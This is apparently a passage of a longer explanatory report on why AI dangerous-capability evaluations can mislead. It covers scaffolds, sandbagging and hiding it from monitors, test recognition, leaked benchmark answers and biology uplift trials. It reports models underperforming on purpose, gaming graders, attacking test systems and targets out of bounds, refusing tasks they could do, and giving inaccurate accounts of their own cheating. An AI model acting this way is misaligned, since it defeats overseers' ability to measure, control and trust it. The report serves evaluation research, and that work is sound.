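New scaffolds can have a similar effect. Google's Big Sleep connected a language model to a code browser and a debugger, and was the first such agent to find a previously unknown, exploitable software vulnerability. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, for an espionage campaign. Building a scaffold takes skill, but anyone can copy the design once it is public.

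Restricted assets include classified data, undisclosed software flaws and military hardware. Few organisations have them, which limits how many potential attackers could use them. But a developer without access to them can't measure how much they would add to a model's capabilities.

One could object that the underlying model still sets the limit, since most of the impressive scaffolds were built on leading models. Goemans and colleagues accept that testing models remains necessary, but they argue that cheaper gains enable more people to do something dangerous, even if the best achievable performance stays the same. Their examples show that such gains occur, but not how often a model has passed its tests and later become dangerous because of them.

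Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* recommends forecasting these improvements and repeating the tests as scaffolds and training methods advance. This works best when the developer still controls the model and can add safeguards. Once people have downloaded a model, the developer would have to anticipate everything that AI researchers might do with it, and couldn't recall the copies after a later warning.

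### Safety margins

A developer that leaves enough margin for error doesn't need to find a model's exact limit. One way to leave that margin is to give testers advantages that ordinary users lack, such as a version without refusals, a large computing budget and permission to train the model. OpenAI did this when it trained a copy of gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible. If these testers fail, a user who has less money and has to get past the safeguards will probably fail too. But a popular model has many users who can experiment for months, so the testers' advantages have to be large enough to make up for that.

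Specifying the attacker also helps. UK AISI's protocol takes into account how much skill, subject knowledge and computing different attackers have. Goemans and colleagues suggest asking what someone with given resources could get from the model in a given time. Testers can realistically answer that question, but they can't rule out every possible prompt. The answer depends on prices, though. An attacker who can't afford 50 million tokens per attempt this year may be able to next year.

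The other approach is to act before a model reaches the dangerous level. METR (2024) recommended a safety margin of this kind to cover later improvements by the developer and by outsiders, especially anyone who steals the model. To estimate how large the margin should be, METR ran preliminary experiments on a mix of moderately easy tasks, using agents built on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and described the results as rough estimates.

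Other estimates of how much elicitation helps are also rough. UK AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as training with five to 20 times more compute would. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* tries to predict such gains for use in companies' safety policies, but warns that its work contains a lot of guesswork.

These figures justify having a margin, but they are a poor basis for choosing its size. METR's experiments used models several generations old, and newer models gain more from extra computing. To set a threshold, testers also need to know how many more hacking tasks a model would solve, and a multiple of training computing doesn't measure that. Based on UK AISI's results for the leading models, a tester with a cap of 2.5 million tokens would have to allow for a horizon seven times longer to cover a user who uses 50 million,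 before allowing for better scaffolds or further training.

Companies don't always explain how their tests account for later enhancements to a model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's safety policy 25% on this. The company had written that its tests considered how people would use the model and whether automated research might improve it. The paper praised the inclusion of automated research but asked for more detail, particularly on models that become more capable with more computing power.

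Developers could measure part of the margin directly by testing each new model twice, first with ordinary effort and then with a much larger budget, more time and further training. UK AISI is also developing ways to predict the results of expensive tests from cheaper ones. Goemans and colleagues consider forecasting most promising for gains from computing, which follow fairly regular trends. They expect gains from new scaffolds to be harder to forecast, and they think even the current gains from restricted assets are difficult to measure.

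## Holding back, leaked answers and prohibited shortcuts

Even with a large budget and a good scaffold, testers have to assume that the model performed as well as it could, had not seen the answers, and solved the tasks as intended. A model that holds back will score below its ability, while one that has seen the answers or takes a prohibited shortcut will usually score above it.

### Underperforming on request

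Most evidence of sandbagging comes from experiments in which researchers told or trained a model to underperform. Taylor and colleagues cite 2024 work by van der Weij and colleagues showing that language models could adjust their performance to match a less capable system's.

Newer models can also conceal what they are doing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, when told to underperform, could do so without alerting monitors designed to catch sandbagging. A monitor is a second model that reads the first one's reasoning and actions. OpenAI also tested whether models could follow arbitrary instructions about their chain of thought, such as avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, GPT-5.5 followed such instructions only 1.7% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%, while Astra's rate was 60.9%. Such control over the chain of thought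 makes sandbagging harder to detect, because a deliberate failure can look the same as an honest one if a tester sees only the model's actions.

The contest between teams from UK AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic, which showed how well further training recovers hidden ability, also tested whether investigators could tell which of five models were hiding ability. Two of them were, Oak and Cedar. The investigators first spent 160 person-hours without being able to train the models, and classified only one correctly. They rightly suspected Oak, but they also suspected all three honest models. They called Cedar "the only model that should be deployed", although it underperformed on almost everything.

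The investigators then had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. They caught Cedar and cleared one honest model, but became less sure about Oak. They finished with two of five correct. Taylor and colleagues assessed ten methods, some only after the contest.

| Method | How well it worked |
|---|---|
| Reading transcripts for suspicious mistakes | Missed Cedar and raised false alarms |
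| Prompting for better performance | Unreliable, with false alarms |
| Having the model write the user's messages | Unreliable |
| Looking for signs of deception in internal activity | Right about Cedar, but misled by harmless habits |
| Looking for signs of sandbagging in internal activity | About as useful as looking for deception |
| Adding noise to internal activity | Ambiguous |
| Breaking internal activity into separate features | Some promising signs |
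| Training on an example from the same test | Restored full performance, with some false alarms |
| Training on an example from another test | Worked on broad sandbagging, not selective sandbagging |
| Training the model not to refuse | Did not work |

False alarms were as much of a problem as missed cases. One honest model, Yew, was a copy of a weak model with extra layers that only made it look larger. The investigators therefore expected it to perform better and found its ordinary failures suspicious. An automated transcript reader flagged another honest model's accuracy of 49.9% as suspiciously close to half.

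The contest may have been harder than real cases, because the opposing team had trained the models directly to underperform. A model that chose to sandbag through its own reasoning might reveal its plan, but it might also adapt to the investigators' methods. In a practice round with simpler models, the investigators identified one of the two sandbagging models and flagged none of the other three. Taylor and colleagues caution that ten models and one team of investigators are too few to estimate a detection rate.

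### Underperforming unprompted

There is much less evidence that models sandbag when nobody has told or trained them to. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that monitoring of Claude Opus 5 had found no sandbagging, and it later reported the same for Claude Mythos 5.1. These reports are mildly reassuring, but the Opus 5 monitoring covered internal use, and a model would have more reason to hold back on a test that could restrict its release. The results for Astra also suggest that a monitor could miss a capable model that was trying to hide its sandbagging.

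A developer could also cause hidden underperformance by accident. Taylor and colleagues point out that training a model not to refuse might remove only its explicit refusals, so that it attempts the task but does badly without saying so. This is a problem for capability testing because testers often use models trained this way.

### Recognising a test

A model that holds back only during tests must be able to recognise them. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from a test or from real use. They used 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones, and chose the questions that worked best for each model. A model's score is roughly the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each company's family did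 best.

OpenAI researchers got an even clearer result when they asked GPT-5.2 to identify which of its own transcripts came from tests (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each type of test as tests, but only 5.4% of those from real ChatGPT conversations. It recognised private tests about as easily as public ones. Its reasoning suggested that it mostly used obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py".

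These figures measure whether a model can recognise a test when asked. Developers also search models' reasoning to see how often they raise the possibility unprompted. Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage before its release, and Astra mentioned that it was being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. At Astra's highest setting, the rate was 50.6%. According to the system card, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about whether Astra was aligned. Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 5 was significantly more likely than earlier models to mention that it was being tested.

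The true rates are probably higher, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) warns that rates based on what models write may be unreliable. The news site Transformer noted that Astra writes out less of its reasoning than earlier models, which could hide some of its awareness. Anthropic also looked for awareness in Claude Mythos Preview's internal activity. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the findings, that activity suggested the model suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests.

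There is good evidence that models behave differently when they are aware of being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which a model's covert misbehaviour increased when researchers suppressed its written reasoning about being tested and decreased when they added such reasoning.

The effect on capability scores is much less clear. A model that recognises a hacking challenge as a test can still try to solve it, and would score lower only if it also had a reason to do badly. Recognising the test could also raise its score by helping it find the answers. *The Evaluation Differential* considers a model that recognises a public benchmark and retrieves the answer key. The model's score would then partly measure its skill at research and at exploiting the test. So high rates of test awareness don't show that capability scores are too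 low, but they mean testers can't rule out sandbagging by assuming that the model mistook the test for real use.

### Leaked answers and faulty marking

Cybench, the public set of hacking challenges used to test o1, is vulnerable to contamination because its tasks come from competitions whose entrants often publish their solutions. A model that remembers a published solution can get the same score as one that works out the attack, but it may do much worse against an unfamiliar system.

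GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 78.5%. OpenAI worried that exposure to old flaws might have affected the results, so it also tested Astra on two new benchmarks, including an internal version of ExploitBench covering June to August 2026.

The best-documented case comes from software engineering. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from public code projects. In each one, the model has to fix a fault, and hidden checks determine whether the fix works. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026, and *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why.

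OpenAI first suspected leaks when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that looked almost impossible. One required a parameter with a particular name that the problem statement didn't explicitly ask for, and GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it remembered the name from the project's release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for up to 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks.

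OpenAI also found errors that made scores too low. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that an earlier model had often failed, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems (16.4% of the benchmark). Some checks rejected working fixes because they required details that the problem statement never mentioned. If no model could pass the faulty problems honestly, the highest score a model could earn honestly would be 83.6%. The leading model had already reached 80.9%.

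OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder leaks. OpenAI later audited that one too and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken.

### Secret tasks and outside scrutiny

The obvious way to prevent leaks is to keep the tasks private, as UK AISI does with most of its hacking challenges. OpenAI also recommends privately written tasks. When developers publish a test, OpenAI advises them to protect it with a password or add a unique marker that lets other companies remove it from their training data.

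Keeping a test suite private makes faulty tasks harder to find. Three experts reviewed every problem in SWE-bench Verified before its release, and many faulty checks still got through. Outsiders can't inspect a private suite for similar mistakes, so they can't tell whether a model scored low because the tasks were too hard for it or because they were impossible. Private tasks may also not stay private, since testers usually have to send them to a model running on the developer's computers.

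Testers can reduce this conflict but not fully resolve it. They could publish tasks after retiring them, or let a few trusted outsiders inspect the current ones. Liu proposes a version of the second option, in which federally funded research centres would check the American government's classified standards. Writing fresh tasks for each round would limit leaks, but it would take time that outside testers rarely have before a release. Testers can also use public and private tasks together, as the two institutes did with o1. If a model does far better on the public tasks than on private ones of similar difficulty, they should suspect contamination.

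### Cheating in UK AISI's hacking tests

Private tasks don't stop a model from looking for shortcuts during the test. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defines cheating as reaching a goal through an action that is outside the task's scope or against its rules, whether or not the model intends to deceive. In a hacking test, where the model is supposed to break into only certain systems, it might cheat by attacking the computer it is running on, probing the marking software for the answer, or searching the internet for a published solution.

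The institute used an automated monitor to review five models' attempts at its hacking tasks. Nobody had told the models to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates of attempted cheating, including 67 of 475 runs for GPT-5.4. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that the other four models also had 475 runs each.

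| Model | Runs with a detected attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

These are lower bounds, because the monitor may have missed some attempts. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval for GPT-5.4 would be about 11% to 17%, so its higher rate than the other two OpenAI models could be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview. UK AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it cheated, and thinks the details of training matter more.

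In one case, the testers accidentally set a task that was impossible to solve. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to get into UK AISI's testing systems, which set off a security alert. UK AISI says the attempt could have succeeded if the institute had not built those systems securely.

Asking the models about their conduct did not work well. They didn't consistently admit to cheating, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Some seemed to think the rules allowed it, and may have misunderstood them.

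The models' written reasoning was also unreliable evidence. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating, because the model itself determines when to write any. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of prohibited actions in 40% of cases. Even when a model's reasoning addressed whether an action would be cheating, the model sometimes went ahead anyway.

The study counted attempts at prohibited shortcuts, whether or not they raised a score. A failed attempt might even lower a score, because the model uses up part of its budget on the shortcut. UK AISI reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and says that to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has affected them.

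A successful shortcut can be hard to mark. A real attacker has no rules to follow, so a model that breaks into the marking system has shown a real hacking skill. But it hasn't shown the skill the task was designed to measure, and a real target has no marking system to break into. A tester could report the break-in separately, which would give readers more information than a pass or a fail.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models exploited flaws in tasks slightly more often when they reasoned for longer, although the effect varied considerably between models. Testers who let a model reason for longer to draw out more ability may therefore also need to check for more cheating.

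### GPT-5.6 Sol's three time horizons

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often in METR's evaluation that METR got three very different estimates from the same runs. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of agent. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it made early submissions containing hidden code that revealed information about the tests METR would use to grade it.

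| How METR counted the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which gives GPT-5.6 Sol an estimate of 11.3 hours. This is probably too low if the model could have honestly solved some of the tasks it cheated on. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos.

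Counting the cheating attempts as successes makes the estimate about 24 times longer, far beyond the range where METR considers its tasks reliable. Excluding those attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks it most needed. The upper end of that interval is more than five years of full-time work.

METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of other leading models. It based this on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but METR's own test, which was meant to support it, contributed little.

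### Why opposite errors may not cancel

It's tempting to hope that a test with errors in both directions comes out about right. If u is the number of tasks that a model passes only because of leaks or shortcuts, and d is the number that it could do but fails because it holds back or the marking is faulty, then

measured score = true score + u − d

The errors cancel only if u and d are equal, which nothing guarantees. Testers usually don't know either number. On SWE-bench Verified, the 31 suspicious successes are 6.2% of the tasks, and the 82 faulty tasks are 16.4%. But a tester can't correct the score by adding the difference, because GPT-5.2 may have solved some of the 31 fairly and would have failed some of the 82 anyway.

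The two errors can also interact. OpenAI found that models trained on a problem were more likely to pass its faulty checks, because they had learned details that the problem statement left out. A model that is better at programming but wasn't trained on the problem could fail, which would give the contaminated model an advantage that averaging over more tasks won't remove.

Even if the totals did match, the errors might affect different tasks. A model could pass three easy hacking challenges from memory and refuse three hard ones it could solve. Its total would be correct, but a tester would wrongly conclude that it couldn't do the hard ones, which matter most for safety. The errors also have different consequences. A score that is too high might lead a company to add safeguards it doesn't need, while one that is too low might lead it to release a dangerous model without safeguards.

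When METR counts cheating as failure, it removes an overestimate but creates an underestimate if the model could have solved the task honestly. Publishing the range of results under different assumptions, as METR did, is therefore more useful than reporting only one result.

### Clearer rules and transcript review

Testers can prevent some cheating by writing clearer rules. UK AISI put GPT-6 Astra in simulated hacking tests where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly prohibited using it. Astra often suspected that the environment was simulated, so it's unclear how often it would attack outside targets in a real one.

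A good result on one test of cheating may not carry over to another. In a test that OpenAI designed after the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. But in UK AISI's simulations, Astra did attack targets that were out of bounds.

Transcript review can catch test scores that are too high or too low. In one study, UK AISI analysed 6,390 transcripts of nine models attempting 71 private hacking tasks ten times each. The institute did not name the models, which were released between February 2024 and May 2025.

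One model refused to engage with the task in at least 30% of its attempts. In those transcripts, 95% of its messages were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that", and it usually sent them through the tool for submitting answers. It called that tool about 60,000 times in 710 attempts. UK AISI concluded that it couldn't say whether the model could solve the tasks it hadn't tried. Pass@10 protects against occasional refusals, but not against a model refusing the same task every time.

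Other models gave up more gradually. They stopped using their tools and instead declared the task impossible, asked the user for help or wrote long summaries of their progress. Different prompts might have kept some of these models working, so their scores may also have been too low.

Many of the transcripts were over 10,000 words long. The researchers read a sample, then used keyword searches and a language model to check for particular problems. These methods find obvious refusals and tool failures, but the sandbagging contest showed that they can miss subtle underperformance and wrongly flag a model that isn't sandbagging. UK AISI also warns that faster releases may leave outside testers too little time for careful checks.

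### Simulated deployment

Another approach makes the test almost indistinguishable from ordinary use. Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying information, and cut each one off after a user's message. They then had an unreleased model write the next reply, and a second model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user or producing prohibited content. After the release, they ran the same checks on real conversations to see whether the test had correctly predicted the model's behaviour.

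The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. The simulation looked much more like real use than conventional tests did. On all three measures of evaluation awareness, the rate in the simulation was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real conversations.

When a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. In the categories where the researchers could compare it with OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for predictions based on the prompts. But for GPT-5.4, it was no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same. Its worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The simulation predicted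 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. The researchers think this error came mainly from differences between the simulated and real software, which they may be able to fix.

Simulation is harder when a model acts as an agent, because its actions can change files and other systems. The researchers had another model produce realistic responses to the agent's commands, using a copy of the original code. When a model was asked to tell real coding-agent work from simulated work, it mistook the simulated version for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to chance. OpenAI used a similar method before releasing GPT-6 Astra. On 54,218 coding tasks, Astra had 34 serious cases of misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the method did not eliminate test awareness, which appeared in Astra's reasoning in 9.6% of the runs, up from 2.8%.

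Outside testers don't have the private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection. Predictions based on it were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent OpenAI data. That is good enough for a rough independent check on ordinary chatbot use, but they did not test a public substitute for agents.

Simulated deployment measures how a model usually behaves, so it can't replace a dangerous-capability evaluation. People rarely ask for help with a pathogen or an attack on a power grid in ordinary conversations, and a model that never gives such help in the simulation might still be able to. The simulation is also likely to miss very rare failures. If a catastrophic failure happened once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million would have only about a 10% chance of including one. Because the conversations come from people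 using an older model, they may not include the requests that people will make once they discover what the new one can do.

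## From biology test scores to help with a real weapon

Even a perfectly accurate score covers only the tasks in the test. In biology, those tasks are all proxies, so a developer has to argue from them to the risk of a real attack.

An attacker generally needs knowledge of the biology, a workable plan, materials and equipment, the laboratory skill to carry out the plan, the ability to produce enough of the weapon, and a way to use it. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, describe a similar sequence and conclude that AI so far helps mainly with digital tasks and much less with physical ones.

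An attacker has to complete every step, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step, given success so far. If a model doubles the chance of making a workable plan and changes nothing else, it doubles the overall chance of success. But doubling a one-in-a-million chance only raises it to two in a million, and the chance stays at zero for someone who could never carry out the plan.

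| Kind of test | Links it reaches | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Question sets | Knowledge | Whether a person could use the answers |
| Troubleshooting questions | Knowledge and the reasoning part of laboratory skill | Working with one's hands |
| Planning trials | Knowledge and planning | Carrying out the plan |
| Laboratory studies | Planning and laboratory skill, with safe substitutes | Obtaining materials, large-scale production and use |

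Tests only partly cover the step of obtaining materials. Companies that make DNA to order screen requests for dangerous sequences, and one computer test measures whether a model can design a way past that screening. Anthropic plans to stop using this test. Its automatic grading may reject approaches that would work and pass designs that would not produce a functional virus.

### Expert-level questions

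The best-known biology suite is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity group SecureBio. Its questions describe practical problems in virology laboratories, often with images. They leave out explicitly hazardous material, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), so the test measures even dangerous knowledge only indirectly. Each question has between four and ten statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects all the true statements and no others. Virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, with 15 to 30 minutes per question and access to any resource except language models and colleagues.

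In 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and outperformed 94% of the virologists. Leading models now score between 50% and 60%. Anthropic reported 58% for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 54% without OpenAI's coding software and beat every human expert on each of SecureBio's four knowledge tests.

Models passed the experts' average long ago, so the test no longer provides much reassurance. In an essay published by METR (2026), Luca Righetti explains that companies could once use biology benchmarks to help rule out risks, because models did worse than experts. But a high score doesn't show whether a model is dangerous.

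Small changes in format also affect the results. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, noticed that OpenAI had used an easier version of VCT with one correct answer per question. On that version, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, which suggested no progress. On the harder version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Anthropic's recent update to its own version of the test reversed the ranking of two Claude models, although the company considers the differences too small to matter.

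### Novices with and without a model

A model's test score doesn't show how much the model helps a person. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) measured that help in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, using difficult tasks done on a computer. Ten people without scientific backgrounds answered written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between using models and using only the internet. Another 47 people, with scientific or technical backgrounds, each worked under just one of these conditions on longer coding and agent tasks. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks.

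Access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, roughly a 3.5-fold increase. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is a ratio of odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), not of accuracy.

On VCT, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without them, while experts scored 22.2%. Models working alone often did better than novices using them, which suggests that the novices weren't using the models' full capabilities.

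The advantage disappeared on one set of long virology tasks, where novices averaged 53% with models and 58% without. Everyone doing those tasks had received the key scientific paper, which Zhang and colleagues suspect removed much of the searching that a model would have helped with. The result is less reliable because the participants' instructions left something out and the models sometimes refused to help, but it still suggests that how much a model helps depends on what people already have.

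The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a task closer to laboratory work, in which non-experts wrote protocols (step-by-step laboratory instructions) for recovering a virus. Those who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol (interval 2.8 to 7.9) compared with people who had only the internet. Their success rate was higher by a smaller factor than their odds. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, the rate for those using models would be 54%, or 2.7 times as high.

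The institute marks protocols out of ten, and a score below five means that an essential component is missing. It also confirmed in a laboratory that selected AI-written protocols were feasible, so its marks are better evidence than an expert's opinion of a document. But a protocol that works for a trained scientist may not work for the novice who asked a model to write it.

### Developers' planning trials

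OpenAI ran an early trial with 100 participants, comparing access to both GPT-4 and the internet with access to the internet alone. Chan and colleagues report that any improvement in accuracy was mild and not statistically significant. They also cite an exercise by the research organisation RAND that found no significant difference in the viability of attack plans.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) compared seven developers and listed a trial only for Anthropic. In that trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and some could use Claude without its safeguards. Graders from the consultancy Deloitte marked the plans.

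Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 with more highly trained people, PhD-level biologists without weapons expertise. They had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a difficult virus from synthetic DNA. Scientists had already published the method. Graders checked for 18 critical failures, any of which would ruin the procedure.

The 12 biologists who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures and did significantly better than six who had only the internet. Ten who used Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. But in an earlier trial, ten people who used the older Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6. The older model may have seemed better than Opus 4.6 because its users could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three, or by chance, since the groups were so small.

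Even the best protocol the biologists wrote with Mythos Preview had two critical failures. The model working alone with tools averaged 4.0 critical failures over five runs, so the biologists added little to what it could write by itself. Anthropic cautions that a significant gap would remain between writing even a perfect protocol and carrying it out.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported a different kind of exercise for Claude Mythos 5.1. Five PhD-level biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, planned a defence against an engineered crop disease. The graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from those of general microbiologists, and one generalist team outscored a specialist team on every measure. Seven of the nine participants thought the task would be impossible without the model. These results suggest a model can make up for missing specialist knowledge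 when planning such a defence. But every team had the model, so the exercise can't measure how much it helped.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The strongest evidence about hands-on work comes from a randomized trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, with Righetti as a senior author). The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

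All participants first received four hours of training in using language models. From late June to late August 2025, they could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, where they worked without guidance. The researchers set goals but gave no protocols, and participants had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Those in the model group could use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

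The five tasks were modelled on producing a virus from its genetic sequence. In the first, participants practised measuring small volumes of liquid. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), and producing a virus commonly used in gene therapy research. In the fifth, participants measured RNA. The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing all three core tasks. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

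Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The ratio of the success rates was 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62). The difference was not significant, but the result is compatible with models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

The model group did better on four of the five individual tasks. In cell culture, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without (P = 0.059). The difference narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold, even though Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which makes it easier for an improvement to reach significance. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider (79.7% to 62.5%) and statistically significant. The model group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner.

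Because so few people finished the core tasks, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks. They estimated that models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They also divided the work into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the model group than of the comparison group reached the step. These results suggest modest help, but they deserve less weight than the main outcome because the researchers chose the pooled analysis after seeing the low completion rates.

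| Study | People | Task | Result with models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Computer-based biology | Odds of success 4.16 times as high |
| UK AI Security Institute | Non-experts | Writing a virus-recovery protocol | Odds of a feasible protocol 4.7 times as high |
| Anthropic | 12 biologists with Mythos Preview, 6 with only the internet | Writing a virus-recovery protocol | Significantly better, but no complete protocol |
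| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Three core laboratory tasks | Success rate 0.79 times as high, not significant |

The benefit looks smaller in the laboratory than in written exercises, but the studies used different people, tasks and measures. Chan and colleagues warn against comparing the studies' estimates directly.

### What a null result from mid-2025 says about late 2026

The trial was too small for the success rates it found. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core tasks. Given the internet group's actual rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. It is fairly good evidence against the very large effect the researchers had planned for, but much weaker evidence against a moderate one.

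The result still surprised most specialists. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict it: 30 forecasters with strong records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median prediction was 12% for the internet group and 27% for the model group. Virologists were furthest off, with median predictions of 30% and 40%, respectively.

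Learning the result changed the forecasters' views of the danger only slightly. Their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, whether accidental or deliberate, fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65 people who answered both surveys, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them. The forecasters gave a median risk of 0.7% when asked to imagine a repeat in which 25% of people succeeded with models and 5% succeeded without them.

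Models have improved since the trial. Leading VCT scores have risen from about 44% to almost 60%, and biologists made fewer critical errors with Mythos Preview than with Anthropic's earlier models. During the trial, models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials for the cloning task, and better models could plausibly avoid those mistakes. People may also have become better at using models. In the trial, 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a failed experiment.

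But better models may not produce much better laboratory results. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because watching someone work teaches technique better than reading about it. People who used the models more heavily were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. The UK AI Security Institute, however, reports that novices in its own laboratory studies were more likely to succeed if they interacted more with a model. More determined novices may have asked more questions, so this correlation alone doesn't show that the model caused their success.

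The forecasters expected a repeat of the trial in 2026 to produce similar results. Their median prediction was that 7% of the model group would succeed. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues still relied on the 2025 trial for evidence about novices in the laboratory. That trial therefore can't establish that current models provide little help, nor can the newer written scores establish that they provide a lot. Anthropic said that month that it was difficult to know with full confidence whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use such weapons. It has chosen to apply safeguards as if its recent models could.

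### Is hands-on skill a real barrier?

Sceptics of high test scores argue that the main obstacle is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that scientists learn by working alongside others and struggle to write down. A novice may contaminate cells even after a model explains how to avoid it, and may not notice bad advice or know what to ask next. On this view, a test made up of experts' questions overstates how much a model would help someone who couldn't have written them.

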